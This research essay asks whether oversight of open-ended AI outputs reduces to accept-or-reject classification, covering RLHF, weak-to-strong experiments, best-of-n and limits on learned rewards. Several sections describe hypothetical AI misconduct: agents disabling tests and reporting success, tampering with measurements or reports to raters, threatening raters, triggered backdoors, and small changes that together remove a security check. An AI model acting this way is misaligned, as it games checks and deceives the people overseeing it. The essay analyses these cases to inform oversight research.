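# Can oversight of open-ended AI outputs be reduced to accepting or rejecting them?

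## Background: weak supervisors, judges and the classification experiments

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. One of the main ways developers steer language models is to have people rate the models' answers, then train the models to give answers that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. They usually can when the answer is short and factual, but they often can't judge a long program, a proof or a research plan, or can't do so in the time they have.

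Researchers study oversight by having a small model supervise a larger one. Most of these experiments use classification, in which the models sort given items into two classes, such as right and wrong answers. But the systems that people want to oversee write code, proofs and plans, for which nobody has a list of possible answers to sort. One defence of the experiments is that this difference doesn't matter, because overseeing any output ends in a decision to accept or reject it, which is a classification. Judging this defence requires knowing how ratings are used in training and what the experiments measured.

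### How ratings train a model

The policy is the model that produces the outputs. A judge is a person or a model that takes a task and an output and returns a verdict or a score. A binary judgment is a verdict with two possible values, such as accepting or rejecting one output, or preferring one of two outputs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and then goes through three steps:

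1. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any pair of prompt and answer a single number. The reward model is a judge that stands in for the people.
3. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

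*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method (RLHF) to problems that are hard to specify, where people recognize what they want more easily than they can write it down. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now also train models on the result of that check. They use RLHF for much of the rest.

The second step needs a way to get from choices to numbers, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r(x, y)*. The model then gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *y₁* to answer *y₂*:

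$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and 3 points gives 95%. The formula allows for raters who sometimes pick the worse answer, so it can describe a noisy or unreliable judge, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

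The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4, for example, does not by itself mean that an answer is good enough. A developer who wants the reward model to accept or reject single answers has to get a threshold from somewhere else.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each comparison, with *y⁺* the preferred answer and *y⁻* the other, the algorithm tries to reduce the loss

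$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

*HPS* (2025), a paper on preference training, explicitly treats training a reward model as a classification problem. That seems right, because each item is a pair of answers and its class is which of them the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

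The third step, however, uses the reward model differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers fit the reward to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch may make the agent worse. During policy training, the reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, and the training keeps changing the policy to produce answers that score higher.

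A simpler way to use a judge leaves the policy as it is. In best-of-n, one draws *n* answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x, y_i)$$

With *n* = 1 the judge has no influence, while with *n* = 1,000 the user gets whichever of the thousand answers the judge scored highest, for good or bad reasons. Researchers like the method because they can control how strongly they select on the score by changing only *n*.

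### Supervising a more capable model

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example and adds that models already produce vast amounts of code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) starts from the premise that direct human supervision no longer keeps up with either the amount or the difficulty of what reasoning models do in training.

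Some researchers respond by improving the supervision, giving the supervisor an assistant, a critique or a debate between models. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses the term "scalable oversight" only for this work. Other researchers leave the supervision weak and ask whether a strong model can learn from it and still outperform its supervisor. This is called weak-to-strong generalization, and researchers developed the classification experiments to study it.

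In 2023 no model surpassed human ability in every area, so Burns and colleagues experimented on an analogy in which a small model took the place of the human. They finetuned a small pretrained model on correct labels (finetuning is further training on a narrower set of data). This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. They trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those flawed labels. They trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels to serve as the ceiling, the best the large model could be expected to do. The researchers then gave all three models the same test and scored the results against the correct labels.

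The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In an invented example, the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the ceiling model 80%, and the student 72%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

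Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how often the student errs. A supervisor at 90%, a student at 93% and a ceiling at 95% also give a PGR of 0.6, but this student errs on 7% of items, compared with 28% for the student in the first example. Even with a PGR of 1, the first student would have been wrong on 20% of items. For someone who plans to use the student as a judge, the remaining errors may matter more than the share of the gap it has closed.

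Training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, errors included, so it isn't obvious that the student should beat the supervisor. Burns and colleagues argued that the large model has already learned most of what the task needs in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy its supervisor and end with a PGR of 0. EleutherAI, a research group that later found positive PGRs with openly available models on 21 language datasets, concluded that the method depends on the student not reproducing the labels too well, even though it is trained to reproduce them.

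### What Burns and colleagues tested

The experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model was GPT-4 itself, and the smallest was trained with about a ten-millionth as much compute.

Most of the evidence comes from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, science questions and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into a binary task. They split each multiple-choice question into separate items, each containing the question, one answer, and a label of 1 if the answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong. They kept equal numbers of correct and wrong answers per question, and where one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped items until the two were even, so guessing scores 50%. They also replaced each model's last layer, which normally produces words, with one that has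 two outputs. In these experiments, the models only classify answers supplied by someone else. Half of those answers are right and half are wrong, which need not resemble the mix that a policy would produce.

Chess puzzles were the only generative task. The model reads the moves of a game up to a certain position and has to produce the best next move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test had 5,000. The task is only modestly generative, because the output is a single move that counts as correct only if it matches the known solution. The weak supervisor supplies its own moves for the student to learn from, rather than judging the student's moves.

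The remaining task is the closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues used the comparison data that OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Each comparison consists of a conversation, two possible replies and a human's choice between them. They trained a small reward model on half of the comparisons and used it to predict the choices in the other half as Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then trained a large reward model on these predictions instead of the human choices. Its test score was the share of pairs in which it ranked the two replies as the human rater had.

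### The results

With plain finetuning on the weak labels, which the paper calls the naive method, students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, though the margin varied considerably.

On the language datasets, even very weak supervisors gave a PGR above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. In chess, the smallest supervisors gave a PGR near zero. PGR could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew, which is a problem if the aim is to supervise ever larger models. The method did worst on the ChatGPT preference data, the task that most resembles training a real assistant. PGR there was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap between the two models was small.

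Burns and colleagues could improve on all of these figures, though no single technique worked everywhere. In chess it helped to go through models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next. On the language datasets the big gain came from an extra term in the loss, which lets the student back its own opinion against the supervisor's:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

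CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a target. The student's prediction is *f(x)*, the supervisor's label is *f_w(x)*, and *f̂_t(x)* is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold *t*. The weight α rises early in training, to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

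That number is the most quoted in the paper, and part of the method behind it is specific to classification. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch falls above it, which makes sense only because they had balanced the classes beforehand. They say this balancing is practical only with a small number of classes. It made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few.

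The gains also depended on the kind of mistakes the supervisor made. When the researchers flipped correct labels at random, the student could average out the noise and become far more accurate than its labels. In another test, they put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The PGR then dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with the naive method, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the extra loss term. Supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students. Burns and colleagues see this as a reason for caution, because future models trained on a great deal of human writing may easily imitate human errors.

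Burns and colleagues used a different remedy for the preference data. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, good and bad alike, without the human choices. This generative finetuning added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR, measured against a ceiling model that had gone through the same preparation. Together with a rule for stopping the training early, it brought the PGR to about 30–40%. But the rule uses the true labels to choose the best stopping point, which Burns and colleagues call cheating, because a supervisor who had the true labels would not need the method. The 30–40% therefore shows what a student might reach if someone found a way to choose that point without the true labels.

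### The step the experiments left out

All the figures for the preference data describe the reward model, which the second step of RLHF produces. Burns and colleagues say they did not study the reinforcement learning step and instead took the reward model's accuracy as the goal. They hoped that weak supervision might one day yield reward models or safety classifiers good enough to align much stronger systems, but they did not train a policy against one in the paper.

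The substitution is convenient and fair for a first study. But comparison accuracy measures only how often the reward model correctly ranks two replies from an existing collection. It doesn't reflect the size of the score differences, which affects reinforcement learning, and it gives every pair equal weight. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both search for high-scoring outputs, so they can find a bad output that the reward model mistakenly scores very high, even if such mistakes are so rare that they hardly change the accuracy.

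Later work has largely kept the classification format. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used three binary classification tasks (chat preferences, checking mathematics and checking code), and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat preferences. In 2023, Burns and colleagues had listed the missing reinforcement learning step as future work, asking whether one can optimize a policy against a reward model that generalizes well from weak supervision. They also listed extending the methods to complicated generative tasks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) again left out the reinforcement learning step in the conference version of the paper, and added that it would be interesting to study directly how well weak reward models can align policies.

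## The argument that accepting or rejecting is enough

Burns and colleagues tested judges without using them on a policy, and one can defend this choice by arguing that a reliable judge is all that oversight needs. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Overseeing an output ends in a decision to use it or not to use it.
2. The decision depends only on the task and the output. One can therefore write it as a function *v(x, y)*, which is 1 if output *y* is acceptable for task *x* and 0 if it isn't.
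3. A strong model can learn this function from a weak supervisor's labels.
4. Anyone who has an accurate judge can steer a policy with it, by discarding the outputs it rejects, by best-of-n, or by training the policy on its verdicts.

If all four hold, the classification experiments test the difficult part of oversight, and it doesn't matter that they used quiz answers instead of programs. The argument is appealing partly because it assumes nothing about how long or complicated an output is, so a 300-page proof and a tweet each get one verdict.

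### Where the argument comes from

In this general form the argument is a reconstruction. Burns and colleagues don't claim that all oversight comes down to accepting and rejecting. In an appendix, they list some abilities that people might want to draw out of a superhuman model, and they phrase each as a yes-or-no question:

- Does this behaviour put human lives or well-being at risk?
- Is this statement true?
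- Does this behaviour faithfully follow the user's instruction?
- Does this code contain serious vulnerabilities or backdoors, and is it safe to run?

Burns and colleagues describe two ways to use the model's answers. In the best case, the model answers so robustly that developers can turn it into a reward model and safely train a policy against it. It then has to stay accurate throughout the policy's training. At the other extreme, people use the model as an oracle, putting questions to it by hand and using the answers to work towards a better method. The oracle only has to answer questions that people thought of, and Burns and colleagues think it could help even if it is not entirely robust.

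The same appendix lists the plan's assumptions. One concerns overoptimization, which means optimizing a policy for a judge's score until true quality falls while the score still rises. Burns and colleagues assume either that a small amount of optimization will be enough or that developers can make the judge robust to more. They also assume that the strong model has a concept such as honesty and extends it to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. They say they don't think these assumptions hold by default, so they present both learning the function and using it on a policy partly as hopes for others to test.

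In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike (2023), a coauthor of the paper, lists eight ways to combine the two approaches, many of which involve a strong reward model trained on weak labels. In one, people compare answers with the help of an AI assistant, and developers train the most powerful model on those comparisons to act as a reward model, then train agents against it. In another, the reward model judges only the smallest subtasks of a larger task. A more modest proposal uses the reward model only to evaluate a policy trained by other means, which requires the reward model to be accurate but does not train the policy against it.

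Besides the missing test under optimization, Leike acknowledged another weakness. Relying on a model to generalize to tasks that people can't evaluate takes a "leap of faith", and he said he was not a fan of making it. A superhuman model would probably know when people were making that leap, so that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them.

In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh proposes training the model on fields that are as hard as the field of interest but in which people can judge the work well. The design of secure cryptography is a possible example. The model would then have to generalize from one field to another, instead of from easy problems to hard ones. Ansh expects this to be easier but says it is far from guaranteed. The broader hope remained in 2026, when Anthropic wrote that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would open up problems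 whose outcomes nobody can grade.

The published proposals closest to "accept or reject" concern guardrails, systems that check another system's outputs before they take effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that an action or answer leads to harm and reject it if the probability passes a threshold. This guardrail would make a binary judgment on each output without changing the system that produced it. But it only has to recognize harm, not judge whether the output is any good.

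### What a perfect judge would give

Suppose for the moment that the judge never makes a mistake. The policy produces output *y* for task *x* with probability *π(y | x)*. The user draws an output, keeps it if the judge accepts it, and otherwise draws again. The chance that the judge accepts a single draw is

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, v(x, y)$$

By Bayes' rule, the output that the user ends up with has the distribution

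$$p_*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, v(x, y)}{Z(x)}$$

This is the policy's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Unacceptable outputs have probability 0, and the probability of every acceptable output rises by the same factor, 1/*Z*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, which the policy produces with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The judge accepts the first three, so *Z* is 0.5. After filtering, their probabilities are 20%, 44% and 36%. It takes two draws on average to get an accepted output.

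Filtering also changes the policy as little as possible. The usual measure here is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Take any distribution *q* that produces only acceptable outputs. On those outputs *π* equals *Z* times *p\**, so

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_*) + \log \frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the expression is smallest when *q* equals *p\**. In the five-output example, the minimum is log 2, or one bit. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this filtered distribution as a training target because it keeps every correct solution the original model could already produce.

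Best-of-n gives nearly the same result when the scores are only 0 and 1. If the judge accepts at least one of the *n* draws, and the user breaks ties at random, the chosen output again follows *p\**. The probability that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − *Z*)ⁿ, or 97% for five draws in the example. In the remaining 3% of cases every draw is bad, and the user gets a bad output unless the procedure can return nothing.

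Even with a perfect judge, training can produce something other than the filtered policy, *p\**. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that with a reward of 0 or 1, the training signal depends only on whether an output is correct, not on which correct output it is. A policy that always repeats one acceptable answer therefore earns the same reward as *p\**. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dymetman proves that, as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible policy approaches *p\**. But a real model usually can't represent *p\** exactly, and Dymetman argues that weakening the penalty then tends to drive the model towards a handful of acceptable outputs.

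The five-output example shows how this happens. One imperfect policy produces acceptable outputs 93% of the time, in almost the same mix as the filtered policy. Another produces acceptable outputs 98% of the time, but 88% of its outputs are identical. If the penalty is weak enough, training favours the repetitive policy because its acceptance rate is five percentage points higher, which outweighs everything else.

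A user who needs one working program may not care about lost variety. The loss matters more in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically, because some of the harder theorems may have only unusual proofs. Developers can instead finetune on outputs from the original model that passed the judge. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this directly targets the filtered distribution, and that such methods keep more variety but leave some probability on wrong answers. The fourth premise thus groups together methods that produce different policies even if the judge is perfect. If the judge is imperfect, the policy may also learn to exploit the judge's errors.

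### Three meanings of "reduces to"

The statement that oversight reduces to classification has at least three meanings, and they need very different evidence.

The claim that accepting or rejecting is enough may mean that every output can be accepted or rejected. This is true but uninformative, since someone could accept or reject a million lines of code by tossing a coin.

It can also mean that a judge's accuracy carries over to new outputs. Accuracy is an average over a collection of outputs, and a judge's reference distribution is the collection people trained and tested it on. A policy may produce quite different outputs, and only experiments can show how accurate the judge is on those.

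Finally, the claim that accepting or rejecting is enough can mean that someone who has the judge can find acceptable outputs. That depends on the policy as much as on the judge, because filtering only selects from what the policy produces. For example, Leike suggests that a model with researchers' ability to evaluate ideas could read the whole internet and pick out promising alignment proposals the researchers had never heard of, but such a model would find only proposals that someone had already written.

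One of these can hold while another fails. Lean can check a new proof of a famous conjecture about as reliably as an old one, but checking doesn't produce the proof. Conversely, if a policy's emails are acceptable 99% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 99% accurate and the user easily gets acceptable emails, but the judge contributes nothing.

Using the classification experiments to support oversight of open-ended work requires assuming that accuracy carries over to that work. Using the judge to improve a policy also requires assuming that acceptable outputs can be found. The truism that every output can have a verdict supports neither assumption. The truism also depends on the first two premises, which fail or become hard to defend in several ordinary cases, though they look harmless.

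### Supervision that isn't a verdict

Some supervision happens before there is any output to judge. In a demonstration, a person writes the answer and the model learns to imitate it. The chess experiment worked roughly like this, since the weak model supplied moves instead of judging them. One of Leike's proposals applies weak-to-strong training directly to policies that learn from human demonstrations. Ansh describes a scheme in which a person divides a task among several copies of a language model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together.

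A defender can reply that a demonstration is just an output its author has already accepted, and that someone still has to judge what the trained policy does. That is fair, but it leaves out most of what the demonstration contains. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, while a worked program gives the policy an acceptable output it might never have produced. Classification results may therefore be a poor guide to how well strong models learn from weak demonstrations. Burns and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since a larger student recovered more of the gap on the language datasets but less of it in chess, though chess differs from those datasets in more than its format.

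Instructions are the other main case. One commenter on the paper imagined raters who have to choose between two actions they don't understand at all. Their choices would be more or less random and would no longer express what they want. The commenter thought they would do better to tell the model directly to do a good job and not hurt anyone. Developers would first train the model to follow instructions on tasks that people can judge, then rely on it to follow them on harder ones.

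This seems a good argument against collecting labels that nobody can give competently, but a weaker one against verdicts in general. Developers train models to follow instructions largely by rating their answers, and whether a behaviour follows an instruction is one of the yes-or-no questions in Burns and colleagues' appendix. The proposal also relies on the model to interpret the instruction properly where nobody can check, which is much the same leap that worried Leike. So the defender can keep the premise by treating the instruction as part of the task, but the function that the judge has to learn then includes the difficult question of what "a good job" means in an unfamiliar case.

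Supervisors can also explain what is wrong. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, includes a guardrail that allows an action, blocks it as unsafe, or blocks it as unrelated to the user's request. When it blocks an action, it also returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same computer state. One can describe this as a series of verdicts, with the explanation added to the task each time. But the accuracy of the verdicts doesn't show whether the explanations help. The benchmark itself scores only the verdicts, so two guardrails could get the same score even if only one helped the agent find a safe way to finish its work.

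Rejecting an output has consequences. If an agent is repairing a failing hospital server and the judge rejects every step it proposes, the server stays broken. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails, notes that the threshold for rejection needs separate analysis when doing nothing carries a risk, and that the agent then needs a cautious default action. A defender of accept-or-reject oversight can have the judge assess doing nothing as one more option. But if every option is bad, rejecting them all doesn't help, and the judge has to say which is least bad.

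### Harm that builds up over many outputs

According to the second premise, whether an output is acceptable depends only on that output and its task. But some harms come from several outputs combined. An agent could make forty small changes to a program that each look reasonable when reviewed alone but together remove a security check.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses two separate thresholds. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by at least a set amount α, compared with withholding it. (If the event has probability *p*, its log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) The other threshold limits the remaining risk over the whole deployment. In a hypothetical example, α is 0.2 and each release raises the log-odds by 0.1, so the guardrail allows every release. If the increases add up, fifty releases raise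 the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The probability of an event would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%.

The natural answer is to have the judge read everything the policy has done so far, together with the next output, and accept or reject the whole history. This preserves the premise, because a history can also be accepted or rejected, but it makes the judge's job much harder. Histories are long, few have reliable labels, and the classification experiments used nothing like them. The verdict may also come too late, since rejecting the fortieth change doesn't undo the first thirty-nine.

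A calculation in Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* helps to show why the shortage of examples matters. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all *N* trials so far, and one wants the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next *M*. Assume that the trials are independent, that the rate of acceptable behaviour stays constant, and that before the first trial every rate was equally likely. The chance that the next *M* trials all go well is then

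$$\int_0^1 (N+1)\,p^{N}\,p^{M}\,dp = \frac{N+1}{N+M+1}$$

so the chance of at least one failure is *M*/(*N* + *M* + 1). After 10,000 acceptable outputs, the chance of a failure in the next 100 is about 1%. If the unit is a month of work and people have checked twenty months, the chance of a failure in the next twenty is about 49%. The prior is crude and the exact numbers don't mean much. But moving from outputs to histories leaves far fewer trials to learn from, and each failure may be larger.

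### Facts that the output doesn't show

Two agents each report that their code passes all its tests. One fixed the code and the other disabled the tests. If the judge sees only the task and the report, it has to give both the same verdict, although only the first agent's work is acceptable. If 70% of such reports come from honest work, a judge that sees only the reports can be right about at most 70% of them. More training can't raise this limit, because the input doesn't show whether the agent fixed the code or disabled the tests.

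Researchers call this kind of interference measurement tampering. An AI system might disable tests, replace a camera feed with made-up footage, or threaten the people who rate it. Measurement tampering differs from other cases of weak supervision in that the measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered with them. The supervisor needs to know whether the measurements are genuine, but doesn't need to be smarter.

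A defender would answer by letting the judge see more. The guardrail in *OSGuard* reads the state of the computer as well as the instruction and the proposed action. In a more ambitious scheme, human raters would get a report on thousands of actions and their effects on the code, the bank account and the users' reviews. The researcher who outlined it thought the main threat was that the system would tamper with the report or with how the raters feel about it. Each new record helps only if the system being judged can't falsify it too.

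Developers could also look inside the model. They would train their most powerful model to predict the measurements, then check whether it reaches a favourable prediction the same way it does in cases they trust. This could work if tampering leaves recognizable traces in the model's internal states. The researchers who propose it admit that they haven't found a definition of tampering precise enough to settle which datasets have the right structure. Even if it works, the judge would be classifying a mixture of outputs and internal states, and accuracy on written questions and answers isn't much evidence that it can do that well.

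Sometimes people have to decide whether to trust the model itself, and its outputs so far can't settle that. Hubinger describes a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. No test could include the factors, so every output in testing would look fine, as a safe model's would. A judge could still catch the bad output during deployment, but it would have to check everything the model does and recognize a bad output unlike any it has seen.

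### Criteria that people disagree about

A function gives one answer for each input, so if half of a group of competent readers would accept a research plan and half would reject it, "acceptable" doesn't define a function until someone chooses whose view counts. Burns and colleagues assume that aligning a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe won't require settling how to combine different people's values. That assumption may be reasonable for code with a backdoor, but it is less obviously reasonable for a plan that trades speed against safety.

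The defender can ask for comparisons instead. People who disagree about whether a plan is good enough may still agree that one plan is better than another, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent any remaining disagreement as a probability. But a comparison doesn't show whether either plan is fit to use. Ansh suggests that raters also record how confident they are, so that developers can train the reward model only on the confident choices. This gives cleaner labels but removes the disputed cases from the reference distribution, which may be where people most wanted a judge.

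Another option is to judge outputs by a narrower criterion. Hubinger uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's notion of acceptability, which has two conditions: people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. That probably makes acceptable behaviour easier to distinguish from unacceptable behaviour, but a filter based on this criterion would accept a policy that never does anything useful, so something other than the filter has to produce the high average reward.

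The judge could also allow for several readings of a vague rule and reject any output that breaks one of them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the guardrail estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation. A small experiment in a related paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), shows how this sort of caution can limit what an agent achieves. An agent repeatedly chose between actions, some of which could kill it, while a guardrail blocked any action whose estimated harm passed a threshold. One version of the guardrail used the highest estimate from a set of plausible theories about the world. In its cautious settings it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. When the researchers narrowed the set of theories, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of the dangerous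 actions.

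## Why accuracy on given outputs may not hold for outputs found by search

Burns and colleagues balanced their language datasets, so half of the items in each test were correct. A policy attempting a hard problem may succeed only once in a thousand attempts. Even if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test, an output it approves is much less likely to be correct when correct outputs are that rare.

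### When good outputs are rare

Let *q* be the share of the policy's outputs that are good. The judge accepts a share *t* of the good outputs (true acceptance) and a share *f* of the bad ones (false acceptance). Out of everything the policy writes, a share *qt* is good and accepted, and a share (1 − *q*)*f* is bad and accepted. The share of good outputs among the accepted ones is therefore

$$\frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)f}$$

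A judge with *t* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01 is right 99% of the time, whatever the mix of good and bad outputs. But if only one output in a thousand is good, 100,000 outputs contain 100 good ones and 99,900 bad ones. The judge accepts 99 of the good ones and 999 of the bad ones, so only about 9% of the outputs it accepts are good. The table shows the share of accepted outputs that are good, both for this judge and for one that accepts bad outputs a hundredth as often.

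| Good outputs from the policy | Good share if *f* = 1% | Good share if *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

When one output in a thousand is good, keeping 99% of accepted outputs good requires a judge that accepts only about one bad output in 100,000. A test of ordinary size can't establish a rate that low. On 5,000 bad outputs, a judge that good would make 0.05 false acceptances on average, and a judge ten times worse would make 0.5, so either would probably make none. Testers would need about 300,000 bad outputs, with no false acceptances among them, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

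Balanced accuracy can even rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose a very strict judge accepts only 10% of good outputs and 0.001% of bad ones. It scores 55% on a balanced test, little better than guessing, because it rejects most of the good items. But if one output in a thousand is good, 91% of what it accepts is good, compared with 9% for the judge that scores 99%. Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes building a system just capable and aligned enough to help find better alignment techniques. In the discussion of the post, he wrote that precision (the good share among accepted outputs) matters much more than recall (the *t* of the formula) when judging such a system's proposals, since more computing power can make up for good proposals that the judge rejects. The experiments on weak supervision mostly report accuracy or PGR, which combine wrong acceptances with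 wrong rejections.

### What best-of-n does to rare mistakes

So far the judge has only accepted or rejected. A judge that gives scores also decides which of several good-looking outputs the user gets, and its worst mistakes may have the highest scores. Best-of-n is the easiest case to analyse because it can only return something that the policy drew. The chance that it returns a particular output *y* is at most the chance that *y* appears among the *n* draws:

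$$P(y^* = y) \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \pi(y \mid x)\big)^n \;\le\; n\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

No output becomes more than *n* times as likely as it was before. The same reasoning works for a whole set of outputs. Let *e* be the probability that a single draw from the policy is an output that the judge gets wrong. Then

$$P(\text{the judge is wrong about } y^*) \;\le\; 1 - (1-e)^n \;\le\; n\,e$$

With *e* = 1% and ten draws, the judge is wrong about the selected output at most 10% of the time. With a hundred draws, *ne* reaches 100%, so the simple bound is uninformative. The tighter expression in the middle gives a bound of 63% for a hundred draws, but this exceeds 99% before *n* reaches 500.

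This is a worst case, which occurs only if the judge scores every output it is wrong about above every output it is right about. If its mistakes were unrelated to its scores, it would be wrong about 1% of the selected outputs, however many the policy drew. If it mostly erred by underrating good outputs, selection would avoid its mistakes. All three cases are compatible with a 1% error rate, so anyone planning to use best-of-n needs to know how the errors are distributed across the scores, especially at the top. The error rate also has to be measured on the policy's own samples, not on other models' answers.

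A judge with only two verdicts avoids part of the problem. If the user picks at random among the accepted outputs, drawing more outputs from the policy doesn't lower the share of accepted outputs that are good. But filtering can still make errors much more common. In the example with one good output in a thousand, the judge accepts about 1.1% of what the policy writes, so filtering makes each accepted output about 91 times as likely. The false acceptances, which made up 1% of the policy's outputs, make up 91% of what the user gets.

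Reinforcement learning has no sample count *n* to limit how much more likely a rare output can become. Training can turn an output that the original policy would have produced once in a billion attempts into the trained policy's usual answer. An error rate measured on the original policy's samples then gives no useful bound on the error rate after training.

### Low error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) examines what a learned reward's low error on the reference distribution guarantees about a policy that is optimal for that reward. The error is the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over that distribution, divided by the true reward's range. The paper evaluates the policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

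They first prove that if the reference distribution gives every possible output some probability, a low enough average error keeps regret within any chosen limit. An average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/*m* on an output with probability *m*, so a small enough ε rules out a large mistake on any output. But almost every possible ten-page text has a minute probability under any distribution, so the average error would have to be far lower than any developer could reach or measure.

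In practice, the error has some fixed size, which makes the result much less reassuring. If a bad policy, with a regret of at least *L*, produces outputs whose total probability in the reference distribution is below ε, then some reward function with an average error below ε rates that policy as highly as any other. One such function matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's outputs, which it gives the highest possible reward. Because these outputs are so rare in the reference distribution, the change barely affects the average error.

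Better data may not help either. If more than 1/ε bad policies have no outputs in common, at least one must make up less than ε of the reference distribution, because otherwise their shares would add up to more than 1. Whatever data the developers collect, a reward function could rate that policy at the top and still have an error below ε. For an error of 1%, this takes 101 separate ways of behaving badly, which doesn't seem many for a system that writes long programs.

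The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but its proof constructs the faulty reward function by hand and doesn't show that training would produce it. A real reward model learns general features of good answers and tends to treat similar answers alike, so it may well be right about many outputs that weren't in its training data. Still, the theorem means that a low average error alone can't prove that a policy is good. A defender of the classification experiments needs further reason to think that the judge's mistakes are harmless, such as evidence about how the judge generalizes.

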